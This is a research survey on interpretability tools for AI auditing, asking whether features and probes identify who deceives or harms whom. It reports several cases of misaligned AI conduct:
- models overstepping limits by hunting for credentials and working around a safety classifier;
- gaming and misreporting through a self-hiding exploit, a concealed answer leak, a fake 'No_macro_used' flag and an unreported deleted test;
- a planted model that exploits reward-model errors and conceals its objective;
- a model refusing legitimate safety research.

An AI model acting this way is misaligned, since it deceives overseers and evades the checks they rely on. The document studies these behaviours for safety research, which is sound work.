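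*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found a related flaw. Its probes could detect whether a model had instructions to be honest or deceptive even when the response made no claim that could be true or false. A high score may therefore mean only that the probe detected an instruction to deceive.

These detectors don't distinguish a model that is lying from one that is playing a liar, or playing someone who sincerely believes something false, such as a flat-earther. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that models playing a character largely keep their usual representations of what is true. A good truth probe should therefore flag false statements whether the model is acting or trying to deceive, and the auditor would still have to find out whether anyone was meant to believe them.

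No one appears to have published a test of whether a deception detector can distinguish an assistant that lies from one that accurately quotes a liar, or from one that a user is lying to. An auditor who gets an alarm in such a case can't rely on the detector to identify who lied.

### Harm to whom?

Detectors of harmful requests face the same problem with victims. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct verdict on a request as

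H = h(T, I, C)

where T is the text, I is the intent behind it and C is the context, including who is asking, who the target is and whether the action is authorised. Analysing a malicious program to stop an attack and adapting it for a new one may involve much the same text, but they call for opposite verdicts.

To test whether probes detect such differences, Schwarz used 450 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. The probes were trained on ordinary sets of harmful and harmless requests, where they scored an AUROC of at least 0.996 on five models. On the main set of 70 pairs, they scored between 0.70 and 0.86. At the original thresholds, they still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones (69 of the 70 for Llama).

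The activations did contain the distinction, since probes trained on matched pairs recovered it in all three models that Schwarz tested this way. The original probes had apparently learned something closer to "dangerous topic" than "harmful request", because that was enough to fit their training data.

David and Fomin (2026) found in *Prompted to Discriminate* that probes for malicious inputs work better if the model first receives an instruction to classify the input. On two of three models, asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", with no explanation of either, improved the probes' ranking of inputs as much as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin therefore do not claim that the probes detect whether a request is really harmful.

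Schwarz's pairs contrast requested actions rather than victims. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) sort requests by victim. They matched 2,902 harmful requests with short videos from the user's point of view, as smart glasses would record them. The harm could fall on the user, someone in view, a particular person elsewhere or nobody in particular.

Some models treated these victims differently. Google's small Gemma 4 E4B gave unsafe help with 63% of requests that would harm the user and 51% of those that would harm someone in view, while Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no difference. The requests weren't matched in other respects, so their content may explain part of Gemma's gap. Han and colleagues also asked the models to name the affected party and found that models often recognised a harm but helped anyway.

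This study tests models' written output, not their activations. It also has no category for harm to the operator, the company that runs the assistant. An agent that leaks its operator's data or sabotages the operator's work would be a serious safety problem, whereas a user asking for help with something risky to themselves may need advice or support. There appears to be no published test of whether a harm probe can distinguish between harm to the user, a third party and the operator.

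### A set of controls that would settle it

The missing tests would not be hard to build. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) already uses sets of three prompts in which the task stays the same and the user's intent changes. A test of roles would keep the event and the words as constant as possible and change who does what to whom.

Suppose that a log in the conversation shows whether a backup worked. Later comes the sentence "The backup is complete", in one of these settings:

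| Where the sentence appears | Who deceives whom if the backup failed |
|---|---|
| The assistant tells the user | The assistant deceives the user |
| The user, who has seen the log, tells the assistant | The user tries to deceive the assistant |
| The assistant writes to a client at the user's request | The assistant and the user deceive the client |
| The assistant reports to its operator | The assistant deceives the operator |
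| The assistant accurately quotes a technician's message to a manager | The technician deceives the manager |
| The assistant writes a line for a dishonest character in a story | Nobody outside the story is deceived |

Each setting needs a second version in which the log shows that the backup worked, so the same sentence is true. It also needs a third in which the speaker hasn't seen the log, so the false sentence is a mistake, not a lie.

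The second version matters because a detector can easily tell the assistant's turn from the user's. If s is the detector's average score, the effect of the role is

[s(assistant, lie) − s(assistant, truth)] − [s(user, lie) − s(user, truth)]

Suppose that the assistant's lies score 0.9, the user's lies score 0.8 and true statements from either score 0.1. The effect is then only 0.1, so the detector responds to lies in general. If the user's lies scored 0.2, the effect would be 0.7, and an alarm would be much stronger evidence that the assistant had lied. The same calculation works for victims if the assistant is always the liar and the victim is either the client or the operator.

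Applied to individual features, the set would also separate the explanations for the Secret Agenda result:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | A feature follows the lies closely but has a label about something else |
| Missing features | A probe on the activations detects the lies, but one on all the features does not |
| Topic | The "deception" feature is just as active in an honest conversation about fraud |
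| Role-specific feature | The feature is active for lies by one party and not for the same lies by another |

A test of harm detectors could give an agent the request "Delete the client's accounts and keep mine" or "Delete my accounts and keep the client's". The two requests use almost the same words, so a classifier that only counts words could barely distinguish them. Other pairs would replace the client with the operator. Some versions should state that the accounts' owner has agreed, because deleting someone's accounts with permission may harm nobody.

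As in other tests of roles, the test set should include new names and passive sentences. Researchers should read activations at the words for each participant and report how many lies or harmful requests the detector catches when it raises very few false alarms.

Scripted sentences are seriously limited because the model never chose to deceive anyone. The set also needs cases in which the model lies of its own accord because it stands to gain something. Following Smith and colleagues' point about the sceptical dog owner, researchers could rerun each case after telling the model that the user has already seen the log. If the model still insists that the backup is complete, it may be repeating a habit. If it stops, it was probably taking account of what the user believed, and the deception has a victim that a detector could be expected to find.

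## What did features contribute to audits for hidden objectives?

A hidden objective is harder to find than a single lie because it may appear only as a pattern across many conversations that each look harmless. The best-known attempt to find one with features is Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, from March 2025. One group of researchers secretly trained a model to have a particular objective, and four other teams tried to work out what it was.

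### A model that plays to its graders

Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that score well. The scores often come from a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judgements of quality. Reward models can make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot that has learned about these mistakes can exploit them.

Anthropic invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. The researchers trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that described the mistakes as real. These documents taught the model about the mistakes but did not make it exploit them. A second round of training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the 52.

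The model went on to exploit the other five, along with new mistakes that the researchers introduced during testing. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that the model believed reward models rated them highly. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model's objective was to do whatever it thought reward models would rate highly. The researchers also trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

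The assistant's hidden objective is to exploit the reward model's mistakes and hide this from its overseers. Without the relations between them, the concepts "reward model", "mistake", "exploit" and "hide" would fit other situations equally well, such as an honest assistant explaining to a researcher how another AI might secretly game its training.

### What the four teams had to work with

The teams knew nothing about how the organisers had trained the model. They received the model and a representative sample of its training data, except for one team that had no access to the data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to name errors in reward models as the root cause and identify the 52 errors.

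Auditors found many oddities by chatting with the model, but it gave innocent explanations for them. For example, it might say that chocolate gave a sushi recipe depth of flavour. When auditors asked the model to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they forced its answers to begin with words that suggested a private plan, it sometimes revealed that it was taking care not to mention reward models.

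Three of the four teams won, and the one that lost did not have the training data. The winning teams broke through when they found the small part of the data that described the mistakes. They could then read the full list there or ask the model for everything it had learned about the subject. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and points out that real training data may not contain a handful of documents that explain everything.

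### From a prompt to a feature to a document

The fastest successful audit took one researcher 90 minutes with an SAE. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. For each feature, the team could see the training texts that activated it most. One feature's texts were about errors in reward models, and they led the team to the documents.

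Anthropic later found the documents equally well with a simpler method, semantic search, which ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to a query. Using the same sentence as the query worked because both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. In this step, the SAE had therefore served to search the training data, although it had first seemed to extract knowledge that the model did not reveal.

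The SAE does better in a second test. Suppose an auditor wants to know why there is chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for the recipe turns up only other recipes. But while the model writes the recipe, features for the errors of reward models are active alongside those for cooking. The researchers switched these features on and off and found that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

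That is much better evidence than the 90-minute search provided. Nothing in an omelette recipe is about reward models, so the features must come from something the model associates with the recipe. The switching experiment then connects those features to the model's behavior.

### Would the labels have named the objective?

A label such as "errors in reward models" would have been accurate, and an excellent lead. It would still have left out most of the relation, which had to come from other evidence:

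| Part of the objective | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Reward models make certain mistakes | Training documents, which auditors could reach through a feature's example texts or by search |
| There are 52 of them | The documents, or the model's answers to direct questions about them |
| The assistant acts on them | Its odd behaviour in chats, and the features active while it writes |
| Its beliefs about them cause the behaviour | Switching the features on and off, and the untrained mistakes that it also exploits |
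| It hides this | Evasive explanations, compared with what it wrote after a forced opening |

The features helped show who does what to whom mainly through where in the text they were active. A feature for reward-model errors means little in a conversation about reward models, but it is suspicious in the middle of a recipe the assistant is writing. An auditor who saw the feature's label without its position in the text would have missed that clue.

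The audit was also easier than many real ones would be. Even with no prompt, the model wrote about the errors in 2.4% of its outputs, which one of the researchers called an artefact of how they had trained it.

AI agents have since repeated the exercise. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that uncovers the same hidden goal using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. That behavior was one symptom of the hidden goal, and the agent still had to find out whose approval the model was seeking.

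### Rebuilding the model in the open

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw. They used the same documents about the 52 mistakes, then trained the model on pairs of answers, first to favour answers that exploited the mistakes and later to favour answers that concealed the objective.

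The new model also exploited reward-model errors that the researchers had held back from the second stage, and it was better at concealing its objective. When auditors had the original model write the user's side of a conversation, it revealed something about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples. When they had it continue a third-person account of the assistant, it did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost completely failed on the new model.

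The researchers therefore tried using features. The SAE in the original game was trained partly on the documents about reward models, which made a feature for them much more likely. The replication used a public SAE that was not trained on those documents. The researchers summed each feature's activation at the token that introduces the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in their data, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

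Feature 30277 was active wherever the model exploited a mistake made by reward models, such as when it added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the training documents that described these mistakes. The model seems to have connected many unrelated habits with what it had read about reward models.

The feature's label would have hidden this connection. In ordinary chats with the unmodified Llama, feature 30277 is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and on some discussions of machine learning. A labeller who saw those examples might well write "technical terminology". To find the connection, an auditor would have to ignore the label, look at the phrases where the feature is active in the suspect model and notice that they are all out of place.

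The researchers already knew the list of mistakes when they picked out this feature, and they say they are unsure whether finding it would have led auditors to the objective. Switching the feature off would at least show whether it contributes to the behaviour.

### Concealing answers, read with and without the conversation

An independent researcher then used the released model to look for features of concealment. The researcher used 3,573 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer that concealed the objective and one that confessed it, both to the same prompt. The researcher ran every answer through the model, averaged the activations over each answer's tokens and passed the average to the public SAE. Of the SAE's 65,536 features, the researcher reported 43 that were more active for the concealing answers by a statistically significant margin, after correcting for the number of features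 tested.

The statistics need some care because one of the five example features misses the stated threshold by a factor of about six, and the calculation treated the two answers in a pair as unrelated. The 43 features also do not detect the exploitation itself. The difference disappeared when the researcher repeated the analysis on answers that did or did not exploit the mistakes.

It also disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation. One reason is simple dilution. Both versions of a conversation are identical up to the final answer, so if that answer makes up r of the n tokens,

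difference between conversations = (r / n) × difference between answers

With a 200-token answer at the end of a 2,000-token conversation, only a tenth of the difference remains, while conversations still vary as much as before. The test did not compare each pair directly, which would have cancelled out the shared part, so noise could easily have hidden a real difference. Truncation may also explain the result. The published code cuts texts off after 512 tokens, and if the same limit applied to whole conversations, the longer ones would have lost the final answer.

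Averaging also removes the boundaries between turns. Suppose that in one conversation the user dodges a question and the assistant answers frankly, and in another the assistant dodges and the user is frank. If the turns are equally long, the "dodging the question" feature can have the same average in both, because the average reflects how much evasion there was but not who was evasive.

Reading the answer alone solves this problem for the auditor, who knows that the assistant wrote it. But the model receives only the text, with no user and no question. Its features can reflect how evasive the text sounds, but they would probably be the same if a user had written it. Two of the features fit this description. Feature 6725 is active on phrases like "As an AI language model, I'm designed to…", and feature 53054 is active on answers that praise the question and then drift away from it.

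The researcher also traced four features through the stages of training. The table shows how much more active each one was on concealing answers than on confessing ones:

| Feature | Unmodified Llama | After the documents | After training to exploit | After training to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6725 (stock self-description) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 53054 (praise, then deflection) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
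| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Across the three training stages, the two deflection features separate the answers only after the adversarial training, which taught the model to resist attempts to extract its secret. The researcher infers that this training taught it to deflect questions. In the first column, however, the unmodified Llama already has half of the final difference for feature 53054, so the training may have restored and strengthened an old response to polite evasion. The answers also came from the adversarial training data, so the final model had learned to prefer these same concealing texts.

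Feature 33404 is the most awkward to use for monitoring. It separated the answers best just after the model had read the documents, then almost stopped separating them, and later partly recovered. An auditor who chose it as an alarm at the first stage would have had a much weaker alarm later.

### Whose approval does the model want?

None of these features shows whom the model is trying to please. A feature for approval or high scores could be active whether the model wants to satisfy its reward model, its user or anyone who expresses a preference. The independent researcher tried to settle this by observing the model's behaviour.

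The experiment used five preferences that were not part of the training, such as bullet points or references to historical figures. Each prompt attributed one preference to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers, and then asked one of three ordinary questions. The model answered each combination 50 times, for a total of 2,250 answers. Its answers matched the stated preference 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for readers, a difference well within what chance could produce.

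This is the right kind of test for a question about roles, because it keeps the request the same and changes only the person behind it. However, the result is weaker than one would expect from the number of answers. The automatic checks were very lenient. For example, any answer with more than three line breaks counted as using bullet points. There was also no condition without a stated preference, so many answers might have passed even without one. The pass rate would be exactly 80% if four of the five checks always passed and the fifth never did.

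Stating a preference is also close to giving an instruction, and a helpful model would follow it regardless of whose it was. Testing conflicting preferences, which the researcher also suggests, would be more revealing. The prompt could say that reward models prefer bullet points and the user prefers paragraphs, with the two preferences swapped in half of the trials. If the model consistently sided with the reward models, that would show that their approval mattered more to it than the user's.

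All of these follow-up analyses used the Llama replication. Their findings may not apply to the original Claude model, which had different training and a different SAE.

### Features against other auditing tools

A single model can't show how useful features are in general. In AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an auditing agent one extra tool at a time. With chat alone, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They had a second AI write many varied openings for the target model to continue:

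| What the target model continued | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text, outside any chat | 58.0% |
| A conversation, by writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The beginning of its own answer | 51.6% |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Even on the model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in only 8 of 16 runs with SAEs, compared with 15 with each of two other tools in the table. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in words.

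The effect of tools that read or change a model's internals depended heavily on how the model was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues averaged the results of five such tools. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder adversarial training, the tools raised the auditing agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger adversarial training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points, perhaps because noisy output distracted the agent.

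In the comments on Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement, one reader called the result a "meaningful negative update" for interpretability in audits. The adversarial training had targeted only questioning, but it weakened the internal tools about as much as it weakened questioning. Another reader agreed about today's methods but thought better ones probably exist.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, offer an explanation for the poor results. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. A model might see ten fields about a request and answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models explained their rule honestly, some gave no explanation and some confidently described a false rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

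When the models gave honest explanations, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they did not, methods that measure how much each field affects the answer improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAE features gave no reliable benefit. An analysis of several tools' scores suggests this is because most scores mainly reflected which fields were present and their values. Only the methods that measure influence tracked which fields decided the answer. An auditor could therefore see "oversight" and "logging" among the features without learning whether either affected the model's answer.

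Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here, I is the information the tool adds about the model's decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the decisions and explanations, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. A tool that only repeats what the transcript already shows adds no information, even if its labels are accurate.

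Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, yet the quirk was far easier to detect from the internals of some models than others. Models that acquired the quirk during their normal training were often among the hardest cases. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of their main results.

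In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours that models already had, rather than planting flaws. Agents then predicted how changes to the prompt would affect each behaviour. Agents with tools that read activations did no better than those that only read the transcript.

### Are objectives with a target or beneficiary harder to find?

None of these benchmarks was built to answer this question. Sheshadri and colleagues report success separately for each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours but do not group the behaviours by whether they involve a particular target or beneficiary. Some of their published examples suggest one answer and some suggest the other.

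One behaviour, "contextual optimism", depends entirely on whom the model is talking to. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the internal tools helped. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

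Another model withholds information when users might harm animals. This behaviour has clear beneficiaries, but the agent found it in 60 of 64 runs using chat alone. The agent also reliably caught a model that promotes itself. Having a beneficiary does not make an objective hard to find if the behaviour appears in ordinary conversations.

Contextual optimism may therefore have been hard to detect because the behaviour appears only with certain users. If none of the SAE tool's stock prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, even a perfect feature for "the assistant flatters Anthropic researchers" would not have activated.

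Other studies also leave the question open. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used only a model's inputs and outputs to audit it for secret loyalty to a politician. Auditors detected the loyalty somewhat more often once they knew whom the model favoured, but still seldom. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted racial, gender and age biases in medical models. Three internal tools helped auditors find the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. The groups affected clearly mattered, but the biases could also have differed in how strongly they appeared in the models' answers.

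A fairer test would vary the target while keeping everything else the same. For contextual optimism, an auditor could submit the same mediocre research proposal twice, once from an Anthropic researcher and once from a researcher at another company, and compare which features are active as the model writes its feedback. The auditor would also need a second model that flatters the other company's researchers instead. A feature that was active during flattery in both models would reveal favouritism but not who benefits. If the feature was instead active for the Anthropic researcher in both models, it would probably represent only the employer's name.

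## How do developers read features when they assess a new model?

A developer assessing a new model has no known answer to check its reading of the features against, because nobody has planted a flaw in the model. Anthropic seems to publish more about how it reads features in this situation than any other developer. The system cards for its Claude models describe real episodes from training and testing, with transcript excerpts, the active features and the company's interpretation of both.

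### Choosing which transcripts to read

A model in training produces far more text than people can read, but features can help them pick out the transcripts that deserve attention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a modest use of this method. The company trained an SAE with about 3 million features and monitored a hand-picked set of them on some transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

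Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a much larger effort. The researchers started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly). An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts for these concepts. The researchers used the pairs to find matching features, and added others that had stood out in earlier investigations. They then sampled transcripts during training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.

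A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers dropped the groups in which the model being assessed was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about a character who acted it out. They filtered the rest for worrying behaviour and read the worst cases themselves.

The features in this process need not distinguish between participants. Comparing a text that contains deception with a matching text that doesn't will pick out a feature for deception, whoever the deceiver is. Taking the highest activation also discards its position in the text, so a user's account of being cheated could score as high as the assistant cheating the user. The process distinguishes these roles only at the sorting stage, when another model reads the text. This may be good enough for a first screening, as long as the sorting model identifies the roles correctly.

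The 1% threshold does not measure how common misbehaviour is. If the training transcripts resemble the reference set, each feature will flag about 1% of them even when the model has done nothing wrong. Twenty features together would flag between 1% and 20%, depending on how much they overlap.

Some of the flagged episodes were worth finding. In one, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while Mythos Preview searched a computer for files about how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for doing so because of a bug. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active as it considered emptying the files instead, which it then did. It is hard to name a victim here, since emptying the files was a valid solution to the task, but Anthropic worries that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to override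 restrictions it represents as moral ones.

The company sometimes fixed training problems that the screening revealed, but it never trained the model directly on the feature activations. Doing so could have taught the model to misbehave without activating the features.

### Search results that the user never saw

The Opus 4.5 card describes a case where the model withheld information from a user. An AI auditor was testing an early version of the model by playing the user and making up the results of the model's web searches. The "user" asked what the model would most like to look up, and the model searched for news about interpretability research. The auditor returned fake reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal.

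The model had been instructed that the user would not see the search results. It replied with a cheerful summary of progress in the field, based on its training, as if the search had found nothing else.

A feature for prompt injection was active on the fake reports. Another, for ignoring prompt injections, was active before and during the reply, along with one for fake explanations. A feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active. Anthropic concludes that the model recognised the reports as planted, which may have been why it left them out, and that it represented the omission as concealment.

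The first conclusion makes the case look fairly innocent, because Anthropic had trained the model to ignore suspicious tool outputs and often wants it to do so without comment. Anthropic finds the second conclusion undesirable, because the model seems to treat this behaviour as hiding something from the user.

Developers learn from the transcript that the model is keeping something from the user. The label "Holding back one's true thoughts" would fit equally well if the model were keeping something from its developer. The prompt-injection features don't identify the attacker either. They were most active on messages from people trying to override a model's instructions, but they were also active on instructions planted in search results.

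It isn't certain who the model took the user to be. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, one of the invented users was a researcher who had planted the stories as a test. If the model believed this while it was replying, it could hardly have misled the user about the results, because the user already knew what they contained, but it could still have been evading a test of its openness.

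The researchers also had the model continue a document that analysed the conversation. The analyses were mostly favourable, describing the reply as resistance to an attack, but 12 of 30 mentioned that it could count as uncooperative or deceptive.

When the researchers monitored these features during training, they found the same pattern in several other transcripts. In one, a planted instruction told the model to write in capital letters. The model ignored it without saying so, and the feature for holding back was active again. The model hid little of importance in that case, so the feature may respond to anything the model notices and doesn't mention.

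The same card describes a second omission. The model saw two versions of a file, one with harmless tips and one with instructions for escaping containment, and told the user only about the tips. The auditor had caused the confusion with a formatting error. Anthropic reports feature activations for the first case but not for this one.

### Deception features without a deception

Opus 4.5 also had a feature for fraud or deception that was often active when someone asked the model to play a human character. In one case, the user just wanted to practise for a call-centre job. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive so it could refuse if necessary, but can't rule out that the model regarded the role-play as deceptive. The feature's strongest examples often involve someone with a false identity, so the feature may instead respond to assumed identities,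 whether or not anybody is fooled.

Anthropic used a wider set of tools for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026) combines SAE features with attribution graphs, which trace how features influenced one another and the output, and activation oracles, which here produced free-form descriptions of activations. The researchers also continued to have the model write users' messages.

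One investigation shows why the extra tools were useful. Software returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 told the user that the software had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers suspected a deliberate lie.

The attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and that this earlier result outweighed the software's 492 when the model wrote its reply. The deception features were active on the words after "491", too late to have caused the error. Anthropic concludes that the model inserted the number without intending to deceive, then recognised that its report was misleading.

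An auditor with only a list of features for the whole reply would probably have reported a lie. The features didn't identify a deceiver, but one of the oracle's descriptions did: "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Another description mentioned a "subtly wrong answer", but the answer, 491, was right and only the claim about the software was false.

In a different test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to help disguise test prompts so that an AI model could not tell it was being evaluated. This was legitimate safety research, but Opus 4.6 refused. Features for harmful and deceptive behaviour were active on the user's message, before Opus 4.6 had written anything. Anthropic therefore takes them as evidence of how Opus 4.6 interpreted the request, and explicitly not as evidence of its intent.

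This is a sensible use of position, and it indicates a role that the labels don't. But position becomes less useful once the model starts to reply. The model had said it was refusing because the project would undermine safety tests, which was odd because the project was meant to improve them. The researchers wondered whether this reason was a cover story. On that part of the reply, the only features they found for concealment or false excuses were ones already active on the user's message, which they again attributed to the request.

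They may well be right, but the exception can hide a change in who is deceiving whom. Suppose a deception feature is active because the user has asked for help deceiving someone. If the model then deceives the user in its reply, the same feature may stay active, and a reviewer who discounts it will miss the change. A separate feature for "the assistant as deceiver" would help, as would comparing the deception feature's strength before and after the reply begins.

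### Getting around a check

Most of the worrying actions described in the Mythos Preview card involve too much eagerness to finish a task. In one case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it had no signing credentials, and the user replied that the model had done this before. The model then searched for credentials in places where it should not have looked, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program that supervised it.

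Features for security risks and data leaks became stronger as the search went on. Features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback were active after failed attempts. Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the job outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. It adds that neither the features nor the activation verbaliser gives clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong.

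In a second case, a safety classifier, a separate program that checks the model's actions, stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the decision, but then planned to leave a slot for the setting and add a comment telling the user to fill it in when starting the script. As it wrote the plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these.

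The comment told the user exactly what to do, so the model was trying to get around the classifier. The features alone make it look as if the model was hiding something from its user. The verbaliser's descriptions suggest that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic reconciles these descriptions with the features by reading the features as tracking that the model was circumventing a check, not that it thought this was wrong. The classifier caught the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

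### Why more of a "transgression" feature can mean less transgression

Anthropic describes features for transgressive actions as having a "dual role". Its main example is the feature for unsafe and risky code, which reduced the search for credentials both when researchers subtracted it and when they added a moderate amount. In some other settings, a moderate amount increased the bad behaviour and only a larger amount suppressed it:

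| Change to the feature | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Subtract it | The forbidden action doesn't come up |
| Add a moderate amount | In some settings, the bad behaviour becomes more common; in the credentials case, refusals already reduce it |
| Add a large amount | Refusals take over |

Anthropic suggests that a small amount of the feature brings the idea of the transgression to mind, while a large amount also triggers something like guilt, which leads to refusal. To support this, the company compared the feature with its emotion vectors and found that the ten most similar all represented unpleasant, intense emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top.

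The similarity for those three emotions was only 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. That is higher than one would expect for unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. But squaring 0.13 gives about 0.017, so each emotion accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's explanation but is only weak evidence for it.

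The refusals could also have a different cause. The researchers added the feature at every token, including those in the user's message. This may have made the user's request look dangerous, and Claude models refuse dangerous requests. The refusals fit this explanation, because the model flagged the task as unsafe. To test it, researchers could add the feature only to the user's words in some runs and only to the model's own words in others. If the refusals came from guilt about the model's own conduct, adding the feature to the model's words should produce more of them.

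The dual role complicates transcript screening, which picks out the strongest activations. If natural activations have the same effect as steering, some of the highest scores will come from transcripts in which the model was about to stop. Researchers would then have to read what happened next to find out whether the model stopped or continued.

A feature's effect can also change during training. Anthropic tried to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour became more common as training went on, but found that individual features often had different effects at different stages. Searching the training data for key phrases from the misbehaviour sometimes explained more.

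### From whom was the model hiding its exploit?

In the rare cases that worried Anthropic most, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then covered it up. The clearest case is the exploit in a configuration file that disabled itself after running. The published reading of this episode draws on four kinds of evidence:

| Source | What it contributes | Who was not supposed to notice |
|---|---|---|
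| Transcript | The model calls its approach "sneaky"; the exploit disables itself; a comment explains that this keeps later file comparisons clean | Possibly whoever compares the files |
| Features | Backdoors and malware while the model plans; concealed or deceptive actions as it writes the line that activates the exploit; strategic manipulation as it runs the clean-up | Nobody in particular |
| Verbaliser | Excitement about the exploit; additions meant to look innocuous; a clean-up to avoid detection | A detector of some kind, without a name |
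| Anthropic's reviewers | The model recognised that it was breaking a rule and obscured what it had done | Nobody in particular |

Anthropic doesn't say which person or program the model wanted to deceive. The best clue is the model's own excuse that later comparisons of the file would be clean, which means that any person or program making one would see no sign of the change. The target matters because hiding the change from the user would deceive the person the model was working for, whereas evading an automated check might resemble the workaround for the permissions setting, which the model did not hide from its user.

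One of Anthropic's methods could help settle this. To study destructive actions, it cut transcripts off just before the action and had the model continue them many times. It could do the same just before the clean-up, changing one fact at a time. In one version the user would already have approved the exploit, and in another no automated check would run. If the model stopped cleaning up only when the user had approved, it was probably hiding the exploit from the user.

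In a second, similar cover-up, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without disclosing the leak, and widened the margin of error so that the number would not look suspiciously exact.

No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as the model chose the margin. This is a good use of timing because it separates an accident from what the model did afterwards. Again, however, the features don't identify whose suspicion the model was avoiding, though it was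 presumably that of whoever would assess the answer.

In two training episodes, the verbaliser did name the party. In one, the model had instructions not to use macros (small programs that automate steps in other software). It used them anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used", which did nothing, to true. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned "potential checkers" and a grader, neither of which appeared in the model's visible reasoning.

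In the other episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its report. The verbaliser referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader. They trust the verbaliser here and suspect that the SAE was too small to learn one.

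If so, this is a real example of a dictionary that contained features for the wrongdoing but not for the other party. The evidence is not quite clean, because the task instructions stated that most of the reward came from passing the tests, and the verbaliser's output could have reflected that sentence. Anthropic also warns that such output can include invented details, and it did not test whether the hidden thoughts about a grader affected what the model did.

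### From features to sentences

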